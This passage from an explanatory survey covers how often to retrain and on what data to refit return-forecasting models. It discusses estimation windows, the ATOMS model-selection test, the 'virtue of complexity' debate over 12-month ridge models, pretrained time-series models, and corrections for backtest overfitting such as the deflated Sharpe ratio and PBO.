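|---|---|---|
| All 60 months | 0.58 | 2.98 |
| Latest 12 months | 2.08 | 2.08 |
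| Average of the five forecasts | 0.72 | 1.82 |

The average is close to the best available choice in both cases, without any estimate of the break. (The example flatters it slightly, since its shortest window happens to start at the break.)

*Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows* (Pesaran and Pick, 2010) derives the general result for averaging forecasts across estimation windows. With 100 observations and a break 10 observations ago, averaging beats using all the data by about 4% of the noise variance if the break is 0.4 standard deviations, or 2% a month in the example above. It does worse by about 0.5% if the break is 0.1 standard deviations, and by 0.8% if there was no break. In the paper's simulations, averaging also beat fitting only to the data after an estimated break, until the break was about as large as the noise. For monthly returns, a break that large would change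 the average return by 5% a month, which is hardly plausible.

They then forecast weekly returns on 20 equity index futures. Averaging had the lowest mean error among the methods they tried, but many of the differences were not statistically significant, which is about what one should expect from weekly returns. I still think averaging is the safest default for an owner with no strong view about breaks. Its main drawback is that it requires training several networks instead of one.

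The opposite approach, refitting only on recent data, has done well on less noisy data. In *Enhancing Forecasting Accuracy in Dynamic Environments via PELT-Driven Drift Detection*, Pawar, Hollweg and colleagues (2025) used PELT, an algorithm that divides the inputs into segments by minimising the variation within them plus a penalty for each extra break. They refitted a small neural network only on data after the last break. When forecasting a building's electricity use, its average error was 27% lower than that of a network trained on all the data. On synthetic interest rates, it was 44% lower. But the full-history network already explained 88% of the variation in both cases. With so little noise, s is small relative to d, and the formula above favours dropping old data. They also did not compare their method with an ordinary rolling window, so it is unclear whether detecting the break mattered.

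### The tradeoff between complexity and drift

An average is the simplest possible model. A richer one needs more data to fit, so it has more to lose from a short window. Capponi and colleagues, in a version revised in August 2026, put the choice of model and the choice of window into a single bound. With high probability, and up to a constant factor, a fitted model's squared error exceeds that of the best possible forecast by at most the sum of three terms:

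- **Misspecification:** the excess error of the best model of the chosen type. A straight line has a large one if the true relationship is curved.
- **Estimation error:** the cost of fitting to a limited sample. For a linear model it is roughly the number of predictors divided by the number of observations.
- **Drift:** the most that the probability of any event differs between today and any period in the training window.

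A more complex model lowers the first term and raises the second. A longer window lowers the second and raises the third.

Their example has one observation per period. The true relationship is a straight line plus a small wave of height γ, and the slope of the line moves by η each period. For a linear model fitted to the latest k observations, the three terms are roughly γ², 1/k and kη. The last two are equal when k = η^(−1/2). A kernel model, which can fit smooth curves, has no misspecification but learns more slowly. Its terms are 0, k^(−2/3) and kη, so its best window is about η^(−3/5).

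With η = 0.0001, and ignoring constants, the linear model should use 100 observations and the kernel model about 250. The total error is then about γ² + 0.01 for the linear model and 0.025 for the kernel model. The kernel model is therefore worth using only if the wave is big enough, with γ above roughly 0.12. If drift gets faster, both windows shrink and the wave has to be bigger still. (Researchers dispute whether very large models pay this price, as the next section explains.)

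The exponents are only a rough guide to window length, however. The drift term is as large for a window with one outdated month as for a window full of them, whereas in the single-break formula the harm grows with the square of the old data's share. The drift term also grows in proportion to the drift, while the true bias grows with its square and so is tiny when drift is small. An appendix to the same paper has a finer bound that uses the squared difference between the old and current best forecasts. Applied to this example, it gives windows of η^(−2/3) and η^(−3/4), or about 460 and 1,000 observations instead of 100 and 250. The flexible model needs the longer history under either bound.

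Capponi and colleagues also prove that if past distributions can differ from today's by up to V, no method can guarantee a worst-case drift error of a smaller order than V.

### Selecting a model and a window together

None of this tells an owner which window to use this month, because nobody observes η. Their selection procedure, ATOMS (Adaptive Tournament Model Selection), works from the candidates' past errors instead:

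1. Randomly assign 80% of the days in each past month to training and 20% to validation.
2. Train every candidate, where a candidate is one type of model with one group of settings and one training window.
3. Pick one candidate at random as the pivot and compare it with each of the others on the validation days.
4. Keep the candidates that beat the pivot, and repeat with a new pivot until no remaining candidate beats it.

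The comparison in step 3 is the adaptive part. Two models can rank differently over the last nine months and the last three years, so the procedure has to choose how far to look back. For each possible look-back, it adds an allowance for noise, which shrinks as the look-back gets longer, to an estimate of staleness. The staleness estimate is the largest gap between this look-back's result and that of any shorter one, after subtracting the noise allowances of both. The procedure uses the look-back with the lowest total.

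Suppose a random forest leads a linear model by 2 points over 36 months, with a noise allowance of 1, and the linear model leads by 4 points over the last nine months, with an allowance of 2. The two results differ by 6 points, which is 3 more than the combined allowances. This excess is added to the 36-month look-back's allowance, giving it a penalty of 1 + 3 = 4. The nine-month look-back has a smaller penalty of 2, so its result is used and the linear model is chosen. If the linear model had led by only 1 point over the nine months, the results would have differed by 3 points, which noise could explain. The 36-month look-back would then have a penalty of only 1, and the forest would be chosen.

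Comparing two models on the same days, instead of judging each model's error separately, also cancels much of the noise they share, such as a market crash that hurts both.

### The test from 1990 to 2016

The data are daily returns on 17 US industry portfolios, from September 1987 to November 2016, with 129 predictors. The candidate models are random forests and three kinds of penalised linear regression, trained on windows of 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 months, or on all available history. There are up to 168 candidates per industry, all refitted every month.

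A first check compared only three fixed choices. In each of the three recessions, a linear model trained on the latest 64 months beat a random forest trained on all history in more than half of the industries. Those two differ in both model and window. But in 1994, 1996 and 2003, a random forest trained on the latest 64 months also beat one trained on all history in at least half of the industries, and these two differ only in window.

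The main comparison tests ATOMS against five alternatives. Three of them pick from the same candidates but use a fixed look-back on the validation data. A fourth uses cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the models to part of the last 36 months and tests them on the rest. The fifth is a separate regime-switching model that alternates between two linear regressions. The table gives out-of-sample R² against a forecast of zero, and the monthly Sharpe ratio of a portfolio that weights industries by forecast return and risk.

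| Method | R², all months | R², 1990 | R², 2001 | R², 2007–09 | Sharpe, all months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMS | 0.049 | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.041 | 0.333 |
| 32-month look-back | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.096 | −0.001 | 0.239 |
| 128-month look-back | 0.041 | −0.031 | 0.123 | 0.035 | 0.295 |
| All history | 0.043 | −0.031 | 0.117 | 0.039 | 0.303 |
| Cross-validation | 0.035 | −0.009 | 0.071 | 0.014 | 0.299 |
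| Regime-switching | −0.026 | −0.441 | 0.081 | −0.008 | 0.231 |

Over all months, ATOMS had an R² 14% higher than the best fixed look-back. The "fixed windows" in this comparison are the periods used to judge candidate models, not to train them. With ATOMS or any of the three fixed look-backs, the selected model could have been trained on a few months or many years of data.

The largest gain came in the recession around the Gulf War, from June to October 1990. Capponi and colleagues credit a short look-back that discounted data from before the oil shock, but leaving out the crash of October 1987 may have helped as much. In June 1990 the dataset covered only 33 months, so the 128-month look-back was the same as using all history. The 32-month look-back differed only by leaving out the first few months, which from July included the crash.

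The gain over the best fixed look-back was 0.002 in both 2001 and the financial crisis. Capponi and colleagues attribute the crisis figure to the crisis lasting long enough for the other methods to catch up. Much of the improvement probably came outside recessions, although they describe the gains as concentrated in them. For the five months of 1990 to produce the whole gain of 0.006, they would have to contain about a tenth of all the squared returns in 27 years.

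The shortest fixed look-back did best in 1990, the middle one in 2001 and the longest in the financial crisis. Capponi and colleagues suggest that a longer look-back helps in a crisis because it gives steadier comparisons when data are very volatile and may include a similar earlier crisis. This agrees with Pesaran and Timmermann's result on rising volatility.

In the table, judging models on only the last 32 months gave half the R² of judging them on all history. That difference is far larger than the gain from ATOMS, so an owner who can't run a tournament should at least avoid picking models on recent performance alone.

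### How much the test can support

The Sharpe ratio rose from 0.30 to 0.33, and the paper gives no standard errors for either. Each figure averages 323 monthly ratios, each computed from that month's daily returns. (The printed formula gives daily ratios, but a daily ratio of 0.239 for the equal-weighted portfolio would be 3.8 a year, which is implausibly high, so the published figures are presumably scaled to a month.) A monthly ratio estimated from 21 days has a sampling error of about 1, so the average of 323 has an error of about 0.06. Much of this error cancels in the difference because the two strategies choose from the same candidates, but the gap of 0.03 reaches two standard errors only if their monthly ratios have a correlation above about 0.96.

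The gain looks more fragile under a second portfolio rule, which gave each industry the same weight, long or short according to the sign of its forecast. ATOMS had a ratio of 0.359, compared with 0.351 to 0.354 for the three fixed look-backs. Holding all the industries equally had a ratio of 0.239, so the forecasts were clearly useful, but the method of choosing the model hardly mattered.

Trading costs are understated for all the methods. Capponi and colleagues take a cost of four basis points (0.04%) and divide it by 252, the number of trading days in a year, before applying it to each day's trades. But a trader pays the full cost on every trade. ATOMS turned over about 12 times the portfolio's value each month, so at four basis points per trade the cost would be 0.48% a month instead of about 0.002%. With a Sharpe ratio of 0.33, the portfolio would need volatility of more than 1.4% a month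 to earn that back, and its largest loss from a peak in 27 years was only 3%, which suggests much lower volatility. Its ranking against the fixed look-backs probably wouldn't change, since they traded more.

The R² of 4.9% is also suspiciously high compared with the 0.14% of the best monthly predictor in the earlier table on the equity premium. Fifteen of the predictors are monthly series, including that month's returns on ten stock portfolios, and the paper assigns each month's value to every trading day in that month. The paper mentions lagging the factors to avoid look-ahead, but it does so in the passage on the daily market factors, so the monthly series may not be lagged. If they aren't, a forecast for 3 May uses returns up to 31 May, which would inflate the R² of every method.

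The theory assumes that data from different periods are independent, at least given the underlying state of the market, and Capponi and colleagues list dependence as an open problem. The validation design may make this problem worse, because validation days sit between training days from the same month. A deep tree could learn to recognise a month from its monthly predictors and score well on that month's validation days without having learned anything useful about the next month. However, the result doesn't depend much on tuning, since doubling or halving the main setting of ATOMS left R² between 0.049 and 0.050.

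The sample ends in November 2016, so it excludes the pandemic and the years since. The candidates include no neural networks. Testing up to 168 candidates in each of 17 industries requires up to 2,856 fits a month, which takes little compute for linear regressions but a lot for large networks. Someone using a network could run the procedure with fewer candidates, training the same network on five years, ten years and all history, and using the average of the three forecasts as a fourth candidate.

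Such a comparison would help decide which data to refit on, but not how often to refit. This test does not show how often to refit either, because every method in it refitted every month. A yearly refit on a well-chosen window might have done just as well.

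## Neural networks for US stock returns: yearly refits and very short windows

In an influential 2020 paper, Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu compared methods for forecasting US stock returns, refitting every model once a year. Their data covered almost 30,000 stocks from March 1957 to December 2016. For each stock and month, the models forecast the next month's excess return from 920 inputs, built from 94 company characteristics, eight economic variables and 74 industry labels.

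The neural networks were small, with one to five hidden layers and at most 32 units per layer. Gu, Kelly and Xiu trained each network from several random starting points and averaged the forecasts, because different starting points can produce quite different networks when the data are noisy.

### Yearly refits on data at least 12 years old

They fit the parameters on the oldest data and used the next 12 years for validation. At each refit, they extended the training window by a year and moved the validation period forward by a year.

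| Year forecast | Training data | Validation data |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 1957–1974 | 1975–1986 |
| 1988 | 1957–1975 | 1976–1987 |
| 2008 | 1957–1995 | 1996–2007 |
| 2016 | 1957–2003 | 2004–2015 |

The newest training data were thus always 12 years old. The parameters behind the 2008 forecasts came from returns up to 1995, before the dot-com crash. Later returns were used only to choose settings and to stop training once the validation error began to rise. If a relationship had changed in 2000, the training data would have included no examples of the new relationship until the fit for 2013. In the fit for 2016, four of the 47 training years would have reflected it.

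Gu, Kelly and Xiu said they refit yearly because the computation was heavy and most of their inputs changed only once a year. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because how often a company reports its assets has little to do with how often the relationship between assets and returns changes. Also, the most useful inputs were price trends, which change every month.

The network with three hidden layers did best, with a monthly out-of-sample R² of 0.40% against a forecast of zero. Random forests reached 0.33%, and a linear regression on three inputs reached 0.16%. An unpenalised linear regression on all 920 inputs had an R² of −3.46%, although it was also refitted every year. Every method's R² would have been about three percentage points higher if measured against each stock's historical average instead of zero, a much larger difference than any between the networks.

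A portfolio that bought the tenth of stocks with the highest network forecasts and sold short the tenth with the lowest had a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.35 when larger companies got more weight, compared with 0.61 for the equivalent portfolio based on the three-input regression. These results are dated, because 19 of the 30 test years fall before 2006, and Chen and Welch found that single-predictor portfolios earned less than half as much afterwards.

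The study did not compare yearly refits with monthly refits or a frozen network, so it can't show what the refits contributed. Its results do suggest that the relationships the networks used changed slowly on average. If they had changed every few years, parameters fitted only to data at least 12 years old would probably have failed.

### Rolling or expanding windows

Minghui Chen, Matthias Hanauer and Tobias Kalsbach fitted more than 1,000 models to test how much such design choices matter. Their abstract, which appears in Quantpedia's *Design Choices in ML and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, reports a "non-standard error" 59% larger than the standard error. The non-standard error is the spread in results across reasonable design choices, and the standard error is the usual uncertainty from a limited sample. If a strategy's average monthly return had a standard error of 0.20%, its non-standard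 error would be about 0.32%.

An expanding window was among the conditions under which nonlinear models beat linear ones, which fits the tradeoff between complexity and drift. But this doesn't show how quickly old data become less useful, because the two kinds of window also differ in how much data they hold. Robeco's *Better by design* (2024), a summary from the asset manager where Hanauer works, also stresses that machine learning tends to beat linear models only with certain design choices.

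The seven design choices that Chen, Hanauer and Kalsbach varied include the type of training window but not how often to refit, according to CXO Advisory's *Machine Learning Model Design Choice Zoo?* (2024). A similar study by Lalwani, Meshram and Jindal, described in Quantpedia's *The Impact of Methodological Choices on Machine Learning Portfolios*, compared 1,152 strategies and found that how to weight the stocks and whether to exclude small companies were among the choices with the largest effects. Neither study isolates the effect of refitting more often. Because other choices change the results so much, comparing two studies with different refit schedules would reveal almost nothing about that effect.

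*HARd to Beat* (2024) provides evidence on refit frequency for volatility forecasts, using the HAR model, a linear regression on recent daily, weekly and monthly averages of volatility. The model's accuracy depended heavily on how often it was refitted, even with an expanding window. Some earlier studies had refitted their models only every 250 days, which put HAR at a disadvantage in comparisons with machine learning. Refitting the machine-learning models for every new observation would have taken about 460 times as long as fitting them once.

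A fair comparison should therefore let each model refit as often as its user could in practice. The result may not carry over to returns, because volatility is much easier to predict. A few new observations can noticeably improve a volatility model but may mostly add noise to a return model.

### Fitting 12,000 features to 12 months

In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022) forecast the US stock market's monthly return with models that had up to 12,000 parameters. They refitted the models every month, rather than every year, on as few as 12 months of data.

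The models start from 15 inputs: 14 of Welch and Goyal's predictors and the latest market return. They form thousands of random weighted sums of these inputs and take the sine and cosine of each to produce random Fourier features. A linear regression then forecasts the return from these features. This is equivalent to a network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and never trained, so only the last layer needs refitting.

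When a model has more parameters than observations, infinitely many sets of parameters fit the past perfectly, and some of them forecast badly. Suppose a model has two features, both equal to 1 last month, when the return was 3%. The coefficients (1.5, 1.5) fit that month exactly, and so do (103, −100). If this month's features are 1 and 0.9, the first pair forecasts 2.85% and the second 13%.

Ridge regression avoids the second kind of solution by penalising large coefficients. It minimises the average squared error plus z times the sum of squared coefficients, which gives

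β̂ = (S′S/T + zI)⁻¹ × S′r/T.

Here S is the table of past features, with one row for each of T months and one column for each of P features, r is the list of returns that followed, and I is the identity matrix. As z shrinks towards zero and P exceeds T, the solution approaches

β̂ = S′(SS′)⁻¹r,

which is the smallest set of coefficients that fits the past exactly. This is called the minimum-norm or "ridgeless" solution. In the example it is (1.5, 1.5).

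Once a model has more features than observations, adding features can make its forecasts less erratic. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, cite a formula for the extra error that comes from fitting noise. For large samples with uncorrelated features of equal variance, this error is the noise variance divided by (P/T − 1), where P is the number of features and T is the number of observations. It is ten times the noise variance with 1.1 features per observation, equal to it with two, and 0.1% of it with 1,000. The error peaks when the number of features equals the number of observations and then falls again, a pattern called double descent.

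The same shrinkage also removes real signal. Twelve months of data can determine only 12 of 12,000 independent directions, so if a signal were spread evenly over uncorrelated features, the fit would capture about 0.1% of its variance. The minimum-norm model would then be harmless because its forecasts would be close to zero. The actual features all come from the same 15 inputs and are strongly related, so the actual forecasts don't shrink that far.

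Kelly and colleagues found that market-timing performance rose with the number of features, a result they called the "virtue of complexity". Twelve-month windows did better than longer ones, which is surprising because most of the 15 inputs barely change within a year.

### A weighted average of recent returns

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, explains the result without any learning from the predictors. Multiplying the minimum-norm coefficients by the current features s gives

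forecast = s′S′(SS′)⁻¹r = w₁ × (latest return) + w₂ × (return before that) + … + w₁₂ × (oldest return).

The weights depend only on the features. Roughly speaking, a past month gets a large weight if its inputs resemble today's. With enough random features, the similarity between two months with inputs x and y approaches

exp(−2 × ‖x − y‖²),

the same kind of kernel that maximum mean discrepancy uses to compare datasets. If the inputs have moved a distance of 0.5 between two months, their similarity is 0.61. At a distance of 1, it is 0.14.

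The dividend yield and most of the other inputs change slowly, so the latest month is usually the most similar to the present. The forecast therefore gives most weight to recent returns, which makes it a momentum strategy that bets on recent gains continuing. When the inputs are volatile, even recent months differ from the present, so all the weights shrink and the model takes smaller positions.

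The problem is the short window, not the use of a weighted sum of past returns, since any ordinary linear regression forecast is one too. Over several decades, the dividend yield returns to similar levels many times, so a similarity-weighted average can show what returns usually followed. Within 12 months, the periods most similar to the present are mostly just the most recent ones.

Nagel built a simple rule to imitate the model. It weights the latest 12 monthly returns by 12/78, 11/78 and so on down to 1/78, then divides the total by the average variance of the 15 inputs over those months. In the table, the information ratio is the average yearly return that market exposure does not explain, divided by the volatility of that unexplained return. Both strategies use 12-month windows.

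| Data | Model with 12,000 features: ratio (t-statistic) | Simple momentum rule: ratio (t-statistic) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0.255 (2.42) | 0.388 (3.68) |
| Returns altered to reverse | −0.193 (−1.84) | −0.432 (−4.10) |
| Inputs altered, actual returns | 0.228 (2.16) | 0.388 (3.68) |

On the actual data, the simple rule did better than the model. After adjusting for both the market and this rule, the model's unexplained return fell by about two thirds and its t-statistic dropped to 0.95. Both strategies made almost all their gains before the 1970s.

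For the second row, Nagel added artificial noise to the returns so that gains tended to be followed by losses. The model kept predicting momentum and lost money, though the t-statistic of −1.84 is just short of significance at the 5% level. No method could have learned the new pattern from 12 months of data, because the noise made consecutive returns correlate at roughly −0.1, and a correlation estimated from 12 observations has a standard error of about 0.3. But a model whose forecasts reflected that uncertainty would have predicted returns close to zero and roughly broken even.

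For the third row, Nagel randomly flipped the signs of the inputs' monthly shocks and rebuilt the inputs from them. This removed most of the inputs' information about future returns but kept their slow movement and changes in volatility. The model did almost as well as before.

### The reply, and a second challenge

In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) reply that the recent criticisms have little bearing on the original theory or findings. They distinguish nominal complexity, which is the number of parameters, from effective complexity, which also depends on shrinkage, and discuss how complex models learn from small samples and what limits that learning.

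Some of the dispute is about a placebo test. Kelly and Malamud replaced the inputs with artificial ones that moved just as slowly but had constant volatility, and the strategy stopped working, which suggests that the real inputs contain useful information. Nagel answers that constant volatility also removes the timing element of the momentum strategy, so the strategy would fail under the mechanical explanation too. The sign-flipping test is more informative because it keeps the changes in volatility. It is not conclusive, since the volatility of the inputs might itself help predict returns, as Nagel acknowledges.

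Daniel Buncic found that performance no longer rises with the number of features if forecasts from different random draws are averaged before scoring. Kelly and Malamud respond that an average of many small models is effectively a complex model. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it also means an owner could get the benefit by averaging small models. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) uses only 600 features for its own 12-month windows, on the grounds that the gains from complexity disappear in practice beyond 50 features per observation.

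Guo and colleagues add an intercept to the model, which Kelly and colleagues had left out. The penalty does not shrink the intercept, so as the other coefficients approach zero, the forecast becomes the average return over the training window. To measure the remaining flexibility, they use the effective degrees of freedom,

1 + the sum over all features of d²/(d² + z),

where the d² are the variances of the features along their independent directions. A model with 1,000 features and an enormous z has about one effective parameter, fewer than an unpenalised regression on 15 inputs, which has 16.

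When the penalty was chosen each month using only past data, the median number of effective parameters for 12-month windows was about 2.5. In 48% of months, the procedure selected the largest available penalty, which left the features with almost no effect.

The ridgeless version's out-of-sample R² for 1931–2020 was about −1% relative to the 12-month average, and its strategy added nothing statistically significant to one based on that average. With the penalty that Kelly and colleagues had found best, the yearly Sharpe ratio was 0.55 before 1975, compared with 0.46 for holding the market. From 1975 to 2020, it was 0.35, compared with 0.56 for the market.

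Guo and colleagues also paired each month's returns with a stretch of inputs from a different, randomly chosen date. About two thirds of these mismatched versions had a higher Sharpe ratio than the version with the correct inputs. If the monthly refits had been learning how the inputs relate to returns, the mismatch should have lowered the Sharpe ratio.

The 12-month evidence does not support their broader conclusion that the standard predictors have no real forecasting power, because a one-year window would miss a relationship that takes decades to estimate. Their "historical average" benchmark is also less neutral than it sounds, because an average of the latest 12 returns is itself a momentum forecast. Their finding therefore largely agrees with Nagel's.

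### What each side has shown about short windows

Kelly and colleagues are right on the theoretical point that, with enough shrinkage, a model can have far more parameters than observations without producing wild forecasts. Nagel accepts this and notes that related models for individual stocks do better with 360 months of data than with 12, as one would expect if they were learning something. But the critics have the better case on the 12-month result. When they alter the returns, the inputs and the dates in their tests, the strategy behaves each time much as a momentum rule would.

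Unlike in the textbook case of overfitting to recent data, the forecasts didn't explode. But monthly refitting mostly updated which 12 returns went into the average and didn't adapt the forecasts to a changed relationship. The theory offers little help with a changing market because it assumes a stable relationship. Capponi and colleagues quote Kelly and Malamud as calling for research on models that are robust to structural breaks.

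Very small penalties may also be unwise. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026) cites Shen and Xiu (2025), who found that when signals are weak, ridge regression with many inputs beats a forecast of zero only if the penalty stays well above zero. This is evidence against using the ridgeless version to forecast returns.

Refitting a trained network on a short window could produce the same disguised momentum strategy if the network is extremely wide. Such a network, trained in the usual way, behaves like a kernel regression, as Ontaneda Mijares and Firoozye (2026) explain in *Adaptive Benign Overfitting (ABO)*. The argument applies less directly to the small networks of Gu, Kelly and Xiu. *Adaptive Benign Overfitting* also proposes a method that updates a random-feature model after every observation. On exchange rates and electricity demand, the method was about as accurate as existing kernel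 methods and 20–40% faster. That speed makes frequent updates easier, but the results don't show that updating more often improves forecasts.

A model owner who refits on short windows can easily run two of the critics' checks. The first is to regress the strategy's returns on those of a simple momentum rule and see whether the strategy earns anything the rule doesn't explain. The second is to refit the model with inputs from the wrong dates. If the results barely change, the inputs aren't contributing, and a momentum rule would do the same job without retraining.

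### Models pretrained on other time series

A pretrained time-series model, which is a large network trained on many series from different fields, might avoid the shortage of data. It forecasts a new series from that series' recent values, so its forecasts can respond to new data while its parameters stay fixed. If patterns from other fields carried over to returns, the model would not need regular refits.

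Rahimikia and colleagues (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, compared three ways to forecast stock returns with these models: using public models unchanged, fine-tuning them (continuing their training) on financial data, and training the same kinds of model from scratch on financial data alone. The public models forecast poorly even after fine-tuning, while the models trained from scratch did substantially better. For the Chronos family, they compared the large public version with a small version trained from scratch, so size doesn't explain the advantage.

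A likely reason is that the public models have learned trends and seasonal patterns, which are common in electricity use or road traffic but weak in returns. Rahimikia and colleagues also point out that such patterns don't necessarily help a model rank stocks against each other. The result is a reason to be wary of retraining by incremental updates from a poor starting point.

*Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) compares six pretrained models, used unchanged, with five networks trained separately for each stock. These networks are weak baselines because one stock provides very little training data. Gu, Kelly and Xiu trained each network on thousands of stocks together. A fund would have good reason to switch to pretrained models only if they beat a pooled network of that kind, refitted on a normal schedule.

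Any test on old data also risks leakage. If a model's training data runs to 2024, a backtest on 2020 may include prices from that data. Removing the tested stocks from the training data does not fully solve this, because other stocks, exchange rates and even electricity demand reflect the same pandemic. A model could appear to predict the market's fall and recovery in 2020 because it had learned the pattern from these other series.

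A public model can be tested cleanly only on data from after its training cut-off, and those data accumulate slowly. For a strategy with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1, such a test would take about six years, which is also how long it would take to detect the strategy's decay. Training from scratch allows a longer test, because the owner can fit a separate model for each test year using only earlier data.

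## Choosing a retraining rule by backtest

A retraining rule is as hard to test cleanly as a pretrained model, because even a long market history contains few regime changes. The usual method is a backtest, in which the model's owner simulates several retraining intervals, training windows, drift detectors and thresholds on past data, then keeps the combination that made the most money. This fits the rule to the past, much as training fits the network's parameters, so the owner can overfit the rule too.

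Even in a backtest covering thousands of days, a trigger's threshold matters mainly around the few dates when something changed. Suppose a drift score stays below 2 in ordinary years, peaks at 6 in 2008 and peaks at 4 in 2020. Every threshold between 2 and 4 would have caught both crises without a false alarm, so the history gives no reason to prefer one of them. Their profits will still differ because they trigger refits at different times. US shares stopped falling on 23 March 2020, and a refit a week earlier would have used very different data from a refit a week later. Choosing the most profitable threshold therefore means tuning it to two events.

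### The best of 180 worthless rules

Five intervals, three windows, four detectors and three thresholds make 180 rules. Suppose that none of them has any skill and that their results are independent. Over ten years, the yearly Sharpe ratio of a worthless rule has a standard error of about 1/√10, or 0.32, so a few of the 180 will look good by luck. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for this kind of selection, using an approximation for the expected best of N results:

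expected best = s × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))].

Here s is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across the rules, γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For 180 rules the bracket equals 2.73, so the best worthless rule should show a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 0.86. With five years of data, 45 independent rules are enough to produce a ratio of 1. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proves that a small number of trials can easily produce high simulated performance.

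Real retraining rules are far from independent. Two rules that refit the same network on the same market will hold mostly the same positions, so most of their luck is shared and doesn't create a gap between their results. If every pair of rules has a correlation of ρ, the expected lead of the best rule over the average one is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The expected lead is 0.61 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.27 at 0.9.

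A popular shortcut is to replace the number of rules with an "effective" number that allows for correlation. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (Nikolopoulos, 2026) calculates it by dividing the squared number of rules by the sum of the squared entries in their correlation matrix. For 180 rules with a correlation of 0.9, this gives 1.2, so the search counts as little more than trying a single rule. The shortcut worked well in simulations where strategies formed many separate groups, but badly where they all belonged to one group, as retraining rules for a single network do. With 500 strategies correlated at 0.8, it predicted an average best t-statistic of 1.01, but the actual average was 2.07. The formula above avoids this problem if s is the observed spread of the rules' Sharpe ratios, because correlation already reduces that spread.

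Thresholds also make similar rules behave less alike. Nikolopoulos simulated 1,000 forecasts with a correlation of 0.9 and no real signal. When a strategy traded only on forecasts beyond a high threshold, the average best t-statistic rose from 1.82 to 2.63. A retraining trigger works similarly, since two nearly identical drift scores can cross a threshold weeks apart and lead to different models.

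Schedules are at a disadvantage in a backtest because there are fewer of them to try. With five intervals and three windows, the owner can try only 15 schedules, against 180 triggers. If no rule has skill, the best of 15 results is about 1.74 standard errors above average, and the best of 180 is about 2.73. At a correlation of 0.9 between results, the best trigger would beat the best schedule by about 0.10 in yearly Sharpe ratio through luck alone. The comparison on the Luxembourg bank's transactions had the same imbalance.

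### Deflating the winner's Sharpe ratio

The deflated Sharpe ratio tests whether the winner did better than the best of many worthless rules would have done. LuxAlgo's *Deflated Sharpe ratio*, a guide from a vendor of trading tools, sets out the calculation:

1. Count every rule tried, including the abandoned ones, and compute the standard deviation of their Sharpe ratios.
2. Put both numbers into the formula for the expected best. The result is the hurdle, SR₀.
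3. Divide the winner's lead over the hurdle by its standard error. With T returns and a winning ratio of SR, both ratios measured per period, this is
z = (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) ÷ √[1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × SR²].
4. Convert z into a probability with the normal distribution. The result is the deflated Sharpe ratio.

The square root in the denominator accounts for returns that are not normally distributed. Returns from strategies with occasional large losses have negative skewness and high kurtosis (fat tails), which make an estimated Sharpe ratio less reliable.

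Suppose the winning rule has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.2, or 0.346 a month, over 120 months, with a skewness of −0.5 and a kurtosis of 5. Against a hurdle of zero, z is 3.3 and the probability exceeds 0.999. Against the yearly hurdle of 0.86, or 0.249 a month, z falls to 0.93 and the probability to 0.82. If the rules' returns have a correlation of 0.9, the hurdle is only 0.27 a year and the probability is 0.995. The result therefore depends heavily on how correlated the rules are, which an owner can measure only by keeping the returns of every rule tried.

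A deflated ratio of 0.82 means that a rule whose true ratio equalled the hurdle would score below 1.2 in 82% of samples, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.18. It does not mean that the rule has an 82% chance of being good. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists this confusion among five common errors, along with ignoring the test's power to detect real skill.

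The deflated Sharpe ratio tests whether a strategy has any skill, but the owner wants to know whether one retraining rule is better than another. If the network has a true Sharpe ratio of 1 under all 180 rules, the winner may pass easily without being better than the rest. It is more useful to choose a simple baseline in advance, such as a yearly refit, and subtract its daily returns from those of each rule. The owner can then deflate the Sharpe ratio of these differences, with a hurdle based on how much that ratio varies across the rules.

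### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, look at the selection process instead of the winner. They define the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) as the chance that the rule with the best results on one part of the data ranks below the median on the rest. Their procedure estimates it as follows:

1. Make a table of daily profits with one column for each rule.
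2. Cut the table into an even number of equal blocks of consecutive days, such as 16.
3. Choose half the blocks for selection and keep the other half for testing. With 16 blocks there are 12,870 ways to do this.
4. For each split, find the rule with the highest Sharpe ratio in the selection half and record its rank in the test half.
5. PBO is the share of splits in which that rule ranks below the median.

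They checked the procedure on simulated sets of 100 strategies, of which 99 had a Sharpe ratio of zero.

| Yearly Sharpe ratio of the other strategy | PBO, 1,000 days | PBO, 2,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| 1 | 0.7–0.8 | 0.4–0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1–0.2 | 0–0.04 |

The values near 1 for the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) come partly from how the data were built. Every worthless strategy was rescaled so that its Sharpe ratio over the whole sample was exactly zero, so any strategy with a good first half had to have a bad second half. With ordinary noise, the winner of one half is equally likely to land above or below the median of the other, so PBO averages about 0.5. Another example in the paper searches 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule on a random walk. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and PBO was 0.55. When a real monthly pattern was added to the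 data, the best ratio was 1.54 and PBO fell to 0.13.

For retraining rules, each column should come from a simulation in which every refit used only earlier data. PBO then measures how reliable the choice among rules is. A high value can be harmless, because PBO is also high when all the rules are good and nearly equal. The owner can then take the cheapest one. Bailey and colleagues also warn against searching for the rule that minimises PBO, since that would overfit PBO itself.

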